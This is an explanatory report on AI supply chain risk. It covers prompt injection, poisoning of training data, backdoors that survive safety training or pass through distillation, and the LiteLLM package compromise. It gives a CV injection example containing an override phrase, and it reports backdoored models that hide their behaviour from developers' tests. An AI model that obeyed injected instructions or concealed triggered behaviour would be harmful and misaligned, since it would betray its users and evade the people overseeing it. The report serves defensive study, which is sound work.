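# How Malicious or Incorrect Instructions Spread Through AI Supply Chains, and the Limits of Technical Controls

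## What an AI supply chain is and what is claimed about protecting it

An AI supply chain is all the data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and outside services that an organisation uses to build and run an AI system. Few organisations make all of these themselves. A hospital that wants an AI assistant for its staff will usually rent a model from one company, download software from several others and add its own documents. Each supplied part is called a component. Suppliers closer to a component's origin are upstream, those closer to the final user are downstream, and the organisation that puts the finished system into use is the deployer.

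Supply chain attacks are older than AI. In 2020 intruders compromised SolarWinds, a software vendor, and reached its customers through shared code and automatic updates that the customers had no particular reason to doubt. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *More Parties, More Risks, More Opportunity?*, the intruders gained access to more than 200 public and private organisations, including the US Departments of Homeland Security, the Treasury and Commerce. In *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, the British defence institute RUSI compares such an attack to swapping the bolts in a reputable supplier's warehouse for defective ones. Every product that uses the bolts then has the flaw, and the attacker never has to approach the factories that make those products.

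### The six groups of components

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) divides the AI supply chain into training data, the model, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. It published this guidance in October 2025 and revised it in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Training data are the examples a model learns from, which may come from an organisation's own records, a bought dataset or the open web. The model is the structure that uses learned patterns to turn inputs into outputs. Software means the frameworks, libraries and other programs that developers use at any point in the system's life. Infrastructure is the computing, storage and networking the system runs on, and hardware includes graphics processors and specialised AI chips, along with their drivers and firmware.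 Third-party services range from rented data storage to a vendor that develops and manages the entire system. NCSC-NZ's full guidance, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, covers infrastructure and hardware in one chapter, and the agencies judge most of the risks there to be the same as in conventional computer systems.

This scheme has no separate group for written instructions. The agencies come closest to covering them when they warn that a model may mistake part of its data for an instruction. But instructions are components too, because developers download them, copy them and build on them. In TechTarget's *What Amazon Q prompt injection reveals about AI security*, David Strauss, chief architect of the web company Pantheon, says that before AI, a project's code and a few known resources determined how its software behaved, but now changing a sentence of ordinary English can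 alter that behavior.

### From model weights to skills

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts until the model produces good outputs. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset to suit it to a task. It either changes the original weights or leaves them alone and trains a small add-on file, which works properly only with the exact model it was trained with. A prompt is the text that a language model receives and continues. In a finished product, it normally combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents the system has fetched.

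An agent is a language model that can act through tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a database search or a payment form. The model writes a structured request, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes into the prompt. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a shared connection standard. A skill is an installable package that gives an agent written instructions, and often scripts, for a particular task. Developers share skills through public registries, which TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* likens to app stores.

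### How a document can act as a command

A language model receives all the text in a prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from everything before it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model may comply. David C contrasts this with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats the form's contents as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because nothing in how it works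 marks some tokens as commands and others as data.

Attacks that exploit this are called prompt injection. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines them as instructions that someone places in external content to make a model do something the user did not ask for. It adds that the most effective attacks now look more like attempts to manipulate a person than crude attempts to override the model's instructions.

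A model can also follow an instruction it should ignore when no attacker is involved. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated email client that was told not to act on requests in emails, then asked to summarise some messages. One message, from a colleague planning a team event, asked the recipient for a confirmation, and the model sent it.

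Zverev and colleagues also gave the property a definition that others can measure. Let g be the model, s the task, d the data and x a short extra request, the probe. The separation score is

sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

where D measures how much two distributions of outputs differ and E averages over many examples. The first term is the model's behaviour when the probe sits in the data, and the second its behaviour when the probe sits among the instructions. A model that simply glued both inputs together would score zero. Since D is impractical to compute for a real product, they built 9,160 test cases around telltale words. In one, the task is to classify the sentiment of a business report into which someone has inserted a request for the name of a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model obeyed the data. The practical score takes the cases where the telltale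 word appears when the probe is an instruction, and gives the share of them where the word stays absent when the probe is data. None of the models tested separated the two well. Those models are now old, and the method has outlasted the scores.

Developers have since trained models to rank their sources of instructions. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) puts system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages and tool outputs. Extra training on conflicts between these sources raised a small model's score on one test of resistance to user overrides from 0.76 to 0.91, but its score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86. Following the ranking is a learned tendency that holds most of the time. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes a similar point about delimiters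 and role labels, which it describes as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

### What a buyer can read, and how much of it there is

*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) sorts components by whether their contents reveal how they behave. Program code, configuration files and prompt templates are symbolic, meaning that a competent person can read them and work out what they do. Model weights and everything derived from them are trained, and inspection alone does not show how they will behave. Trained models are also hard to verify with the usual checks because rerunning the training can't be expected to produce an identical file. The distinction is less clear for prompts and skills than for code, because anyone can read a skill's text, but what an agent does with it depends on the weights of the model running it.

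A component can be open to inspection without anyone having read it. To estimate how much code there is to read, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects. They listed the functions an AI system needs, used a language model to propose candidates for each, and kept only those that a primary source documented as being used in production. The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which are other packages they need in order to work. Those packages have dependencies of their own, and the full tree contains 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code. About 83 million of those lines belong to the 48 projects an operator would choose, and the dependencies add nearly four lines for each of them.

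These figures describe a constructed example, and a company with one simple assistant would run far less code. In other respects the count is low, because it does not follow the further dependencies of components written in C and C++, omits links that package managers cannot see, such as calls to graphics drivers, and excludes the contents of datasets, weights and skills. It measures how much code an operator has to trust, not how much of that code is faulty.

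### An example: the insurer's claims assistant

Suppose a motor insurer builds an assistant for its claims staff. The assistant reads a claim, finds the relevant policy wording, checks the repair estimate against market prices and drafts a decision. It can also enter the decision in the payments system. The insurer assembles the assistant in an ordinary way, writing the standing prompt itself and obtaining the other components as follows.

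| Part | Who controls it | What the insurer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, reached over the internet | The model company | Test its answers. It cannot open the weights, or keep a version the company has withdrawn |
| Open-source framework that connects the parts | Its maintainers, and those of every package it depends on | Read the code and stay on a chosen version |
| Document index, a searchable store of policies and claim files | The insurer runs it; claimants, garages and doctors write much of the content | Decide which documents go in |
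| MCP server that supplies repair prices | The price-data company | See the tool descriptions and the answers, but not the code that is running |
| Skill for assessing vehicle damage | Its author, through a public registry | Read it, edit it and keep a private copy |

The document index is the part most likely to mislead, because it contains text that outsiders wrote and the insurer doesn't control. The insurer might reasonably count the index as internal, since it owns the machine, the database and the search software. When a claim comes in, the system puts the most relevant passages from the index into the prompt, so a sentence that a claimant wrote can end up beside the insurer's own instructions.

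The MCP server is hard for the insurer to check because it runs on somebody else's computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that OX Security, which sells security products, found that 67 percent of the MCP servers in its 2026 analysis ran on infrastructure their publishers controlled, where nobody else could verify the deployed code. The skill looks safer because the insurer can read it before installing it, but that check covers only the copy it read. Zenity Labs, also part of a security vendor, told TechRadar that attackers had published harmless copies of existing skills, let the installs accumulate and added malicious instructions later.

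### The claim that technical controls are not enough

A technical control is a safeguard that software or hardware carries out, such as a signature check, a scanner or a limit on what an agent may access. In a 2026 article on AI supply chains, the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data and privacy policy, warns that agents may spread "incorrect or malicious instructions across the supply chain", which includes honest mistakes as well as attacks. It asserts that technical controls alone "are insufficient to mitigate AI-specific supply chain risks", but cites no study for this. In addition to these controls, it calls for active oversight by leaders, training suited to each role and a culture of accountability. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* also concludes that cyber risk is "no longer a technical issue alone".

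The sentence is easy to agree with, partly because it can mean three different things. Evidence for one meaning often doesn't support the others.

Read as a claim about coverage, it means that no technical control catches everything. One missed attack is enough to show that a particular scanner is imperfect. To show that every possible control must be takes either a proof or a long record of failures, across many kinds of control, against attackers who adapt. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, attempt the proof. Their argument turns on whether anything inside a model can tell trusted text from untrusted text by its internal representation. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

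P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 when the distributions never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the best possible detector still errs once in a hundred cases. Any overlap at all leaves some error.

The weak point is that Pant and colleagues assume, rather than derive, the overlap in later stages of processing, where the model has taken context into account. The overlap is obvious for single words, since "write" gets the same initial representation whoever wrote it. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, and it exempts systems in which a separate program outside the model decides which actions may go ahead. Suppose the insurer's payments system rejects every payment above a fixed sum that lacks a clerk's signature. No wording in a claim letter changes that rule, provided the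 agent cannot forge the signature or edit the limit. This technical rule can be complete for the one thing it governs, but it does nothing about wrongly refused claims.

Recent test results also make a sweeping version of the coverage claim harder to defend. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's figures for one benchmark, in which attackers given 15 attempts succeeded in 2.0 percent of cases against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* (The Decoder), which also relies on Anthropic's account, reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios with an agent browsing the web. If those scenarios were independent trials, zero successes would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence.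 So the coverage claim probably still holds for models that must judge text, but with a much smaller share of attacks getting past the controls than a few years ago. The claim also leaves open whether people would catch the attacks that the controls miss.

The sentence can instead mean that protecting a supply chain requires some decisions that no technical control can make. For example, scanning the components cannot settle whether the insurer should let its assistant approve small payments without a clerk, because that depends on what losses the insurer accepts and who answers to a wronged claimant. David C addresses the earlier decision of whether to use a language model at all, and advises that one may be the wrong choice where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Such examples nearly establish the claim, but in this form it is almost trivial, because any safeguard, even a smoke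 alarm, requires someone to decide to use it. Showing that the claim matters in practice requires cases in which the controls worked as designed and harm still followed, because nobody had made the decision or each party thought it belonged to another. NCSC-NZ identifies ambiguity over shared responsibilities between suppliers and customers as a source of security gaps, but gives no such case.

Leaders who pay for training and oversight rely on a third claim, that human and organisational measures reduce the harm that technical controls don't prevent. This is a claim about cause and effect, so neither a theorem nor an example can establish it. Researchers can test human review, in which a person examines a component or proposed action before it takes effect, by mixing tampered components with clean ones and counting how many tampered ones the reviewers catch and how many clean ones they reject.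 The natural test for leadership and accountability is to compare organisations that have the same technical controls but different oversight. Such organisations are hard to find, because a firm with an attentive board tends to have better scanners too. Researchers can instead follow one firm before and after a reform, but the attackers and the models will also have changed between the two measurements.

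## Poisoned training data and hidden behaviour in models

The motor insurer in the earlier example rents its language model, so it depends on training data it has never seen. Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data to change how the resulting model behaves. The usual aim is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. A trigger can be as simple as a particular phrase in the prompt. Without the trigger, the model answers normally, so a buyer who tests it on everyday questions is unlikely to notice the backdoor.

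Developers train most large language models in two stages. Pretraining uses a very large corpus of text, largely from the public web. Post-training uses smaller, mostly private datasets to turn the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. An outsider can usually influence only the pretraining data. The best evidence on poisoning comes from researchers who attacked their own models, so it shows more clearly what an attacker could do than how often real attacks have happened.

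### From a web page to a training corpus

Some shared datasets are lists of web addresses, and the developer downloads the text behind them. An attacker can buy an expired address on such a list and put new text there. Editing Wikipedia is another known way in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a cheaper method, which is to leave comments on ordinary web pages. They estimated the chance that a comment aimed at a random page reaches a corpus by multiplying three probabilities:

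P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)
= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The first figure comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. For the other two, the researchers replaced real comments with poisoned ones in copies of those pages, then ran the copies through the software used to build Dolma 3, an open training corpus. The filters removed more pages than any other step. Rules about length and repetition let through 28.8 percent of the pages, a language filter passed 40.4 percent of those, and a quality classifier passed 47.1 percent of the pages that were left. A filter for duplicate documents made no difference. Text in online adverts never reached the filters, because the archive stores each page before its adverts load.

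At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would need about 6,300, because none would be wasted on pages without them. Both numbers are probably too low, since the estimate assumes the attacker can post on every page with comments, and many sites block automated posting. Graf and colleagues also tested only one set of filters, which was independent of any company, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

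These filters grade how a page reads, so they are unlikely to reject fluent poisoned text, or faulty text that nobody planted. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish and repeated commands but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims written as normal prose. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments before extraction, or comparing copies of a page from different dates and being more suspicious of newly added text.

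### How many poisoned documents a model needs

In earlier experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (individual weights). They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio, so larger models were trained on more text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount.

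They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus. Each one began like an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100.

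A percentage limit on poisoned training data that protects a small model can fail to protect a large one, because a fixed number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of a larger corpus. The 250 documents in this experiment held about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 percent of the 12 billion tokens that the smallest model was trained on at the standard ratio, and 0.00016 percent of the 260 billion for the largest. A limit of 0.001 percent of tokens would allow about 70 such documents in the smaller corpus, too few for the attack to work, but about 1,550 in the larger one, six times as many as the attacker needs.

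The same pattern appeared when Souly and colleagues planted a switch from English to German in a partly trained model, and when they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning test, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. But gibberish is easy to plant, and the team did not put its pretrained models through realistic post-training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not establish that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

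*SilentCall* (2026) also suggests that the number of poisoned examples matters, but it reports much higher numbers for a more complicated behaviour. It describes 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, where the planted behaviour was a hidden tool call. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, and success became common from about 1,000. The share of poisoned examples in the data did not predict the outcome.

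The pretraining results are less favourable to the attacker. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each into an agent that runs commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the 2025 experiment, a 4-billion-parameter agent did this on only 1.4 percent of triggered prompts, even with 32 attempts at each. With twenty times as much poison, the rate was 0.8 percent. They attribute the drop to noise, because they trained only one model at each level. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1 percent of the corpus, the rate was 20.0 percent.

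The figure of 250 documents applies to one simple behaviour, measured before post-training, and it transfers poorly to web comments. The comments in Graf and colleagues' simulation averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 2025 experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 poisoned pages would contain far less poisoned text than 250 of those documents.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

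Clean post-training does not necessarily erase harmful behaviour that a model learned from web data. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper in which Hubinger and colleagues deliberately fine-tuned backdoors into models and then tried to train them out. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived further fine-tuning, training on human feedback, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model against it. Adversarial training sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the behaviour no longer appeared in the developers' tests but anyone who knew the trigger could still produce it.

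Later results are mixed. Souly and colleagues found that continued clean pretraining slowly weakened their language-switching backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that direct preference optimisation (DPO) on clean data worked faster, deactivating a backdoor that had undone a model's training to refuse harmful requests. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

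DPO barely weakened the strongest backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiments. Its trigger was any file path containing a certain company's name, so an ordinary request could set it off. The 4-billion-parameter agent ran the malicious command on 92.0 percent of triggered prompts after fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after DPO and 92.7 percent after a final round of reinforcement learning. A prompt again counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked. The difference may come from what the preference data covered. Both studies used the same Anthropic collection of safety comparisons, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests but has little to do with terminal commands.

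The wording of the poisoned documents also mattered. The successful ones stated the rule in plain prose, for example as a note about a software change. When the documents instead showed sample conversations in which an assistant obeyed the trigger, the final success rate was 3.2 percent. The more effective documents are also harder to filter out because they look more normal. General benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning, since the poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent after pretraining, against 58.3 percent for a clean model.

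Hu and colleagues found that the backdoor grew stronger with model size, from 13.1 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 92.7 percent at 4 billion. Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend for a planted opinion, such as a preference for one car maker over another. In their 1.3-billion-parameter model, poisoning raised the preference by 19.0 percentage points before clean fine-tuning and by only 2.6 afterwards. In their smallest model, the increase fell from 18.6 points to 7.4. The two studies tested different targets, a triggered command and an opinion without a trigger. Neither team trained a model near the size of a commercial frontier model, so it would be unwise to extend either trend that far.

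### What merged and distilled models inherit

A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, and so from the parent's backdoor too, unless the new training happens to remove it. Developers also merge models by averaging their weights. Suppose m models all descend from a base with weights w₀, and fine-tuning changed model i by Δᵢ. Their average is

w₀ + (Δ₁ + … + Δₘ)/m

Averaging leaves the base model's weights, w₀, unchanged, so a backdoor in them stays at full strength. If only one contributor added the backdoor, it is in that contributor's Δ, which the merge divides by m. The formula doesn't show whether this weakens the backdoor enough to stop it from firing.

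Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student receives text and no weights, but Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that checking the text isn't enough to keep the teacher's traits out of the student. They called this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. A teacher instructed to love cats continues sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any answer containing anything but numbers, fine-tune a student on the rest and ask it for its favourite animal. The student often says cats.

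Their explanation depends on the teacher and student sharing a base model. Both start from identical weights, so training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's had moved, and the student acquires the trait too. In the original experiments, the trait did not pass between models with different bases, for example from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

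A shared base model now looks like the main condition for strong transfer, though it may not be strictly necessary. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between the OLMo and Qwen families in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher generated a million number sequences for two students. The Qwen student then named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, and the Llama student in a few percent. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) varied the starting weights and training data of small models separately. Among students whose preference rose above that of every control, the median rise was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student had the same base, and 0.8 points when starting weights and data order both differed.

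Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues traced it to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small add-on to the model. In their tests, the effect vanished when they trained all the weights and mostly vanished when the system prompt at testing differed from the one in training. Tang and colleagues did find transfer when training all the weights, but in a model with only 160 million parameters.

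*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows that a backdoor can pass from teacher to student in the same way as a harmless animal preference. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences then answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than finished text, so training on a published dataset would probably produce a weaker effect.

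Inspecting the numbers for suspicious content would not have caught this. According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), most defences work only if the defender knows in advance which trait to look for. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a method that identifies the acquired trait from the student's LoRA update, without the training data. A simpler precaution is to find out which model generated a dataset, and to be more careful when that model shares a base with the one being trained.

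### Whether a backdoor can be undetectable

The experiments don't show whether better detectors could eventually find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir, 2022) addresses this question mathematically. It proves two results, assuming that the malicious party trains the model and delivers it to the customer, and that standard cryptography is secure.

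The first applies to any classifier and to a customer who can only submit inputs and read answers. Let h be an honest classifier and V a program that checks whether an input contains a valid digital signature. The attacker delivers

h′(x) = h(x) when V(x) = 0, and the attacker's chosen answer when V(x) = 1

Only the holder of the secret key can make a valid signature. Unless the cryptography breaks, a customer without the key could query the model for years without finding an input on which h′ and h differ. However, someone who could read the model's internals might notice the signature check.

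The second result applies when the customer can see everything, including the weights and the training data, but it holds only for certain algorithms that learn from random features. These algorithms draw random numbers to decide which features of the input to measure, then train a simple classifier on those features. The attacker follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random draw. No efficient test can distinguish the tampered model from an honest one. Modern language models do not learn this way, so the result does not cover them.

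A later construction partly closes that gap. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes how Draguns and colleagues showed in 2024 that cryptographic programs can be written directly into the weights of a transformer, the design behind today's language models. This attack also requires control of the weights, which a model supplier has but someone who posts comments on web pages does not.

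Kaneko proves that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, meaning the responses attached to them, cannot plant a trigger that is too hard for a defender to learn. If training on m such examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with m examples of their own can run the same training procedure and recover the trigger about as accurately as the attacker installed it. Kaneko tested one learnable trigger and one hard one. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in a list of numbers, a Qwen model learned it with 91 percent accuracy and the defender recovered it with the same accuracy. When it depended on a secret combination of all the positions, both stayed near the 50 percent expected from guessing.

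The theorem assumes, however, that the defender already has inputs labelled by whether they trigger the backdoor, and a buyer with a suspicious model usually has none. Trigger inversion can help by searching the weights for text that sets off the bad behaviour. Kaneko tested a method of this type, Piccolo, on triggers that required several strings to appear together. It produced good enough examples for triggers of up to eight strings, but with ten strings, most attempts failed within the limit of 10,000 samples. Kaneko also told the search which output the backdoor produced, which a real buyer would not know. These figures measure how well a defender can reconstruct a trigger, not how often a scanner would pick a poisoned model out of a group of clean ones.

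Defenders can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and others proposed defences of this kind in 2025, calling them oblivious defences. For example, if the correct answers follow a linear function f, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. To check a suspicious input x, the defender picks r at random, queries the model on x + r and r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Neither query is likely to contain the trigger, so a model that is right on almost all inputs will probably give the right answer for x as well. The method requires a known mathematical relation between correct answers, which ordinary questions to a language model lack.

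## Tampered software packages, model files and build systems

A backdoor planted in training data works only if it survives filtering and further training. Someone who alters the software around a model avoids that uncertainty, because a computer runs the altered code as written. The best-documented case involving AI software is the March 2026 compromise of LiteLLM, an open-source Python package that lets an application use models from many companies through a single interface. The motor insurer in the earlier example might install LiteLLM deliberately, or have it without knowing because another component depends on it.

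### The LiteLLM compromise

The attackers started with Trivy, an open-source scanner that checks software for known security flaws. Aqua Security, which makes Trivy, reports in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that in late February the attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's automated build system and stole a privileged access token, which works like a password for programs. The Trivy team disclosed the intrusion on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, so the attackers still had access.

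On 19 March they published a malicious version of Trivy. They also tampered with a companion tool that runs Trivy inside other projects' build systems, redirecting 76 of its 77 version labels to altered code. Projects that had used one of those labels for years now received the altered code, which stole passwords and keys and then ran the real scan, so users saw the results they expected.

LiteLLM's build system ran the scanner Trivy as a safety check. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains what went wrong. The build system did not hold Trivy to a fixed version. All its steps, from testing to publishing, shared one environment, where the credentials for publishing new releases were stored permanently. Trivy could therefore read those credentials, although it only needed to read the code it was checking.

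Aqua Security removed the malicious Trivy release within hours and published guidance for users on 20 March. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public registry from which developers install Python software. If the attackers took LiteLLM's credentials on 19 March, LiteLLM had more than four days to prevent the upload by replacing them.

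Published accounts of this last step differ. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CloudSEK, which sells security services, attributed the releases to the poisoned build itself, while LiteLLM described a direct upload that bypassed its build system. CloudSEK later described the two as stages of one attack. A direct upload fits the other evidence better, since neither version had a matching release in LiteLLM's public code repository. The repository stayed clean, so a developer who reviewed the source code there would have found nothing wrong. A valid signature would have shown whether a release came from the usual build system, but LiteLLM did not adopt the PyPI feature that provides such signatures until after the attack.

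Both altered versions searched the machine for cloud credentials, database passwords and other keys, encrypted what they found and sent it to the attackers. The stolen keys could include those that customers use to pay for OpenAI and Anthropic models. The malware in version 1.82.7 ran only when an application loaded LiteLLM's proxy server, which many users never use. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later, and its malware ran whenever any Python program started in the same environment, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. On Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, it also tried to install a lasting backdoor on every machine in the group.

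Luck played a large part in the discovery. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the company found the malware, which it says it was the first to report to PyPI. An MCP plugin running inside a code editor had installed LiteLLM as an indirect dependency. A bug in the malware then made it launch copies of itself until the machine crashed, and an engineer investigated. Without that bug, the theft would probably have gone unnoticed for longer.

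PyPI stopped the spread by quarantining both versions, which prevents new installations, but sources disagree on how long this took. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, based on public download logs. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives two hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. The timelines are incompatible, since PyPI places the first user report 79 minutes after the upload, which is 33 minutes after the quarantine began in FutureSearch's account. PyPI operates the registry and should know when it acted, but its report does not address the discrepancy. LiteLLM advises users to treat any installation up to 16:00 UTC that day as suspect, which covers all three timelines.

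Neither download figure shows how many victims there were, because a build system may download the same package many times a day, and version 1.82.7 could harm only applications that loaded the proxy server.

### How one package reached many products

When a developer installs a package, the installer usually fetches the newest version of each dependency that meets the stated requirements. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a dependency. Of these, 2,054, or 88 percent, had requirements that allowed the malicious versions. Most of them set only a minimum version, which any later release satisfies. The count excludes packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package.

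Developers can protect their own builds with a lock file, which records the exact version and fingerprint of every package. People who used LiteLLM's official container image were also protected, because the image installs fixed versions. But a library's lock file doesn't protect people who install the library, because their installers use only its stated requirements. The insurer could therefore have received the malware through a framework whose own developers were safe.

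PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations fetched the latest version automatically. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, and the estimate is based on 119,000 downloads in 152 minutes, which is about 780 a minute, or 46 percent of the normal rate. FutureSearch's figures would give about 1,020 a minute, or 60 percent.

PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore any release younger than, for example, three days. This would have blocked both LiteLLM versions and an altered release of another package, telnyx, from the same campaign, which stayed available for three hours and 42 minutes. Cooldowns can delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing them with a tool that lets those fixes through. Cooldowns also depend on somebody examining new releases during the wait, and the first person to report the problem with LiteLLM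 had already installed it.

The best estimates of the campaign's reach come from the stolen files. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reports that Hudson Rock, another security vendor, found an archive of 433,909 files, including 118,829 records from build machines that it tied to 2,488 business domains. CloudSEK, using a similar collection, lists more than 2,500 organisations. It told The Hacker News that its total counts captured files, not separate build systems, and that an organisation's presence on the list does not establish that anyone used its credentials.

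Some organisations have confirmed harm. Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, told Fortune that it was one of thousands of companies affected through LiteLLM. The extortion group Lapsus$ claims to hold up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, though it is unclear how the group got it (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The claim concerns theft, not tampering, but an attacker who could write to a supplier's files might be able to poison the private post-training datasets that outsiders can rarely reach.

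Attackers stole about 91.7 gigabytes of compressed data from a European Commission cloud account, according to The Hacker News. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, assessed with high confidence that they got in through Trivy, partly because of the timing and the kind of credentials they sought. The breach did not involve LiteLLM, so fixing LiteLLM alone would not have prevented it.

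Quarantine did not end the danger either, because a stolen key works until its owner replaces it. In July, more than three months after the attack, the FBI warned that the group and its associates were likely to keep using credentials from the campaign. Attackers had also compromised another AI package in May, version 2.4.6 of mistralai, from the model developer Mistral AI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* advises anyone who installed and imported that version to treat every secret on the machine as stolen.

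### Model files that run code when loaded

Model weights are only numbers, but for years developers commonly saved them with pickle, a Python format for storing any kind of object. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding the object, and those steps can call functions on the computer that opens the file. A malicious file can therefore run commands while the model is loading, before anyone has given it a prompt.

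In February 2024 researchers disclosed that roughly 100 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, contained code that would run on any machine that loaded them. Cesarano and Monperrus cite the case as an early sign that AI components lack the integrity checks of ordinary software.

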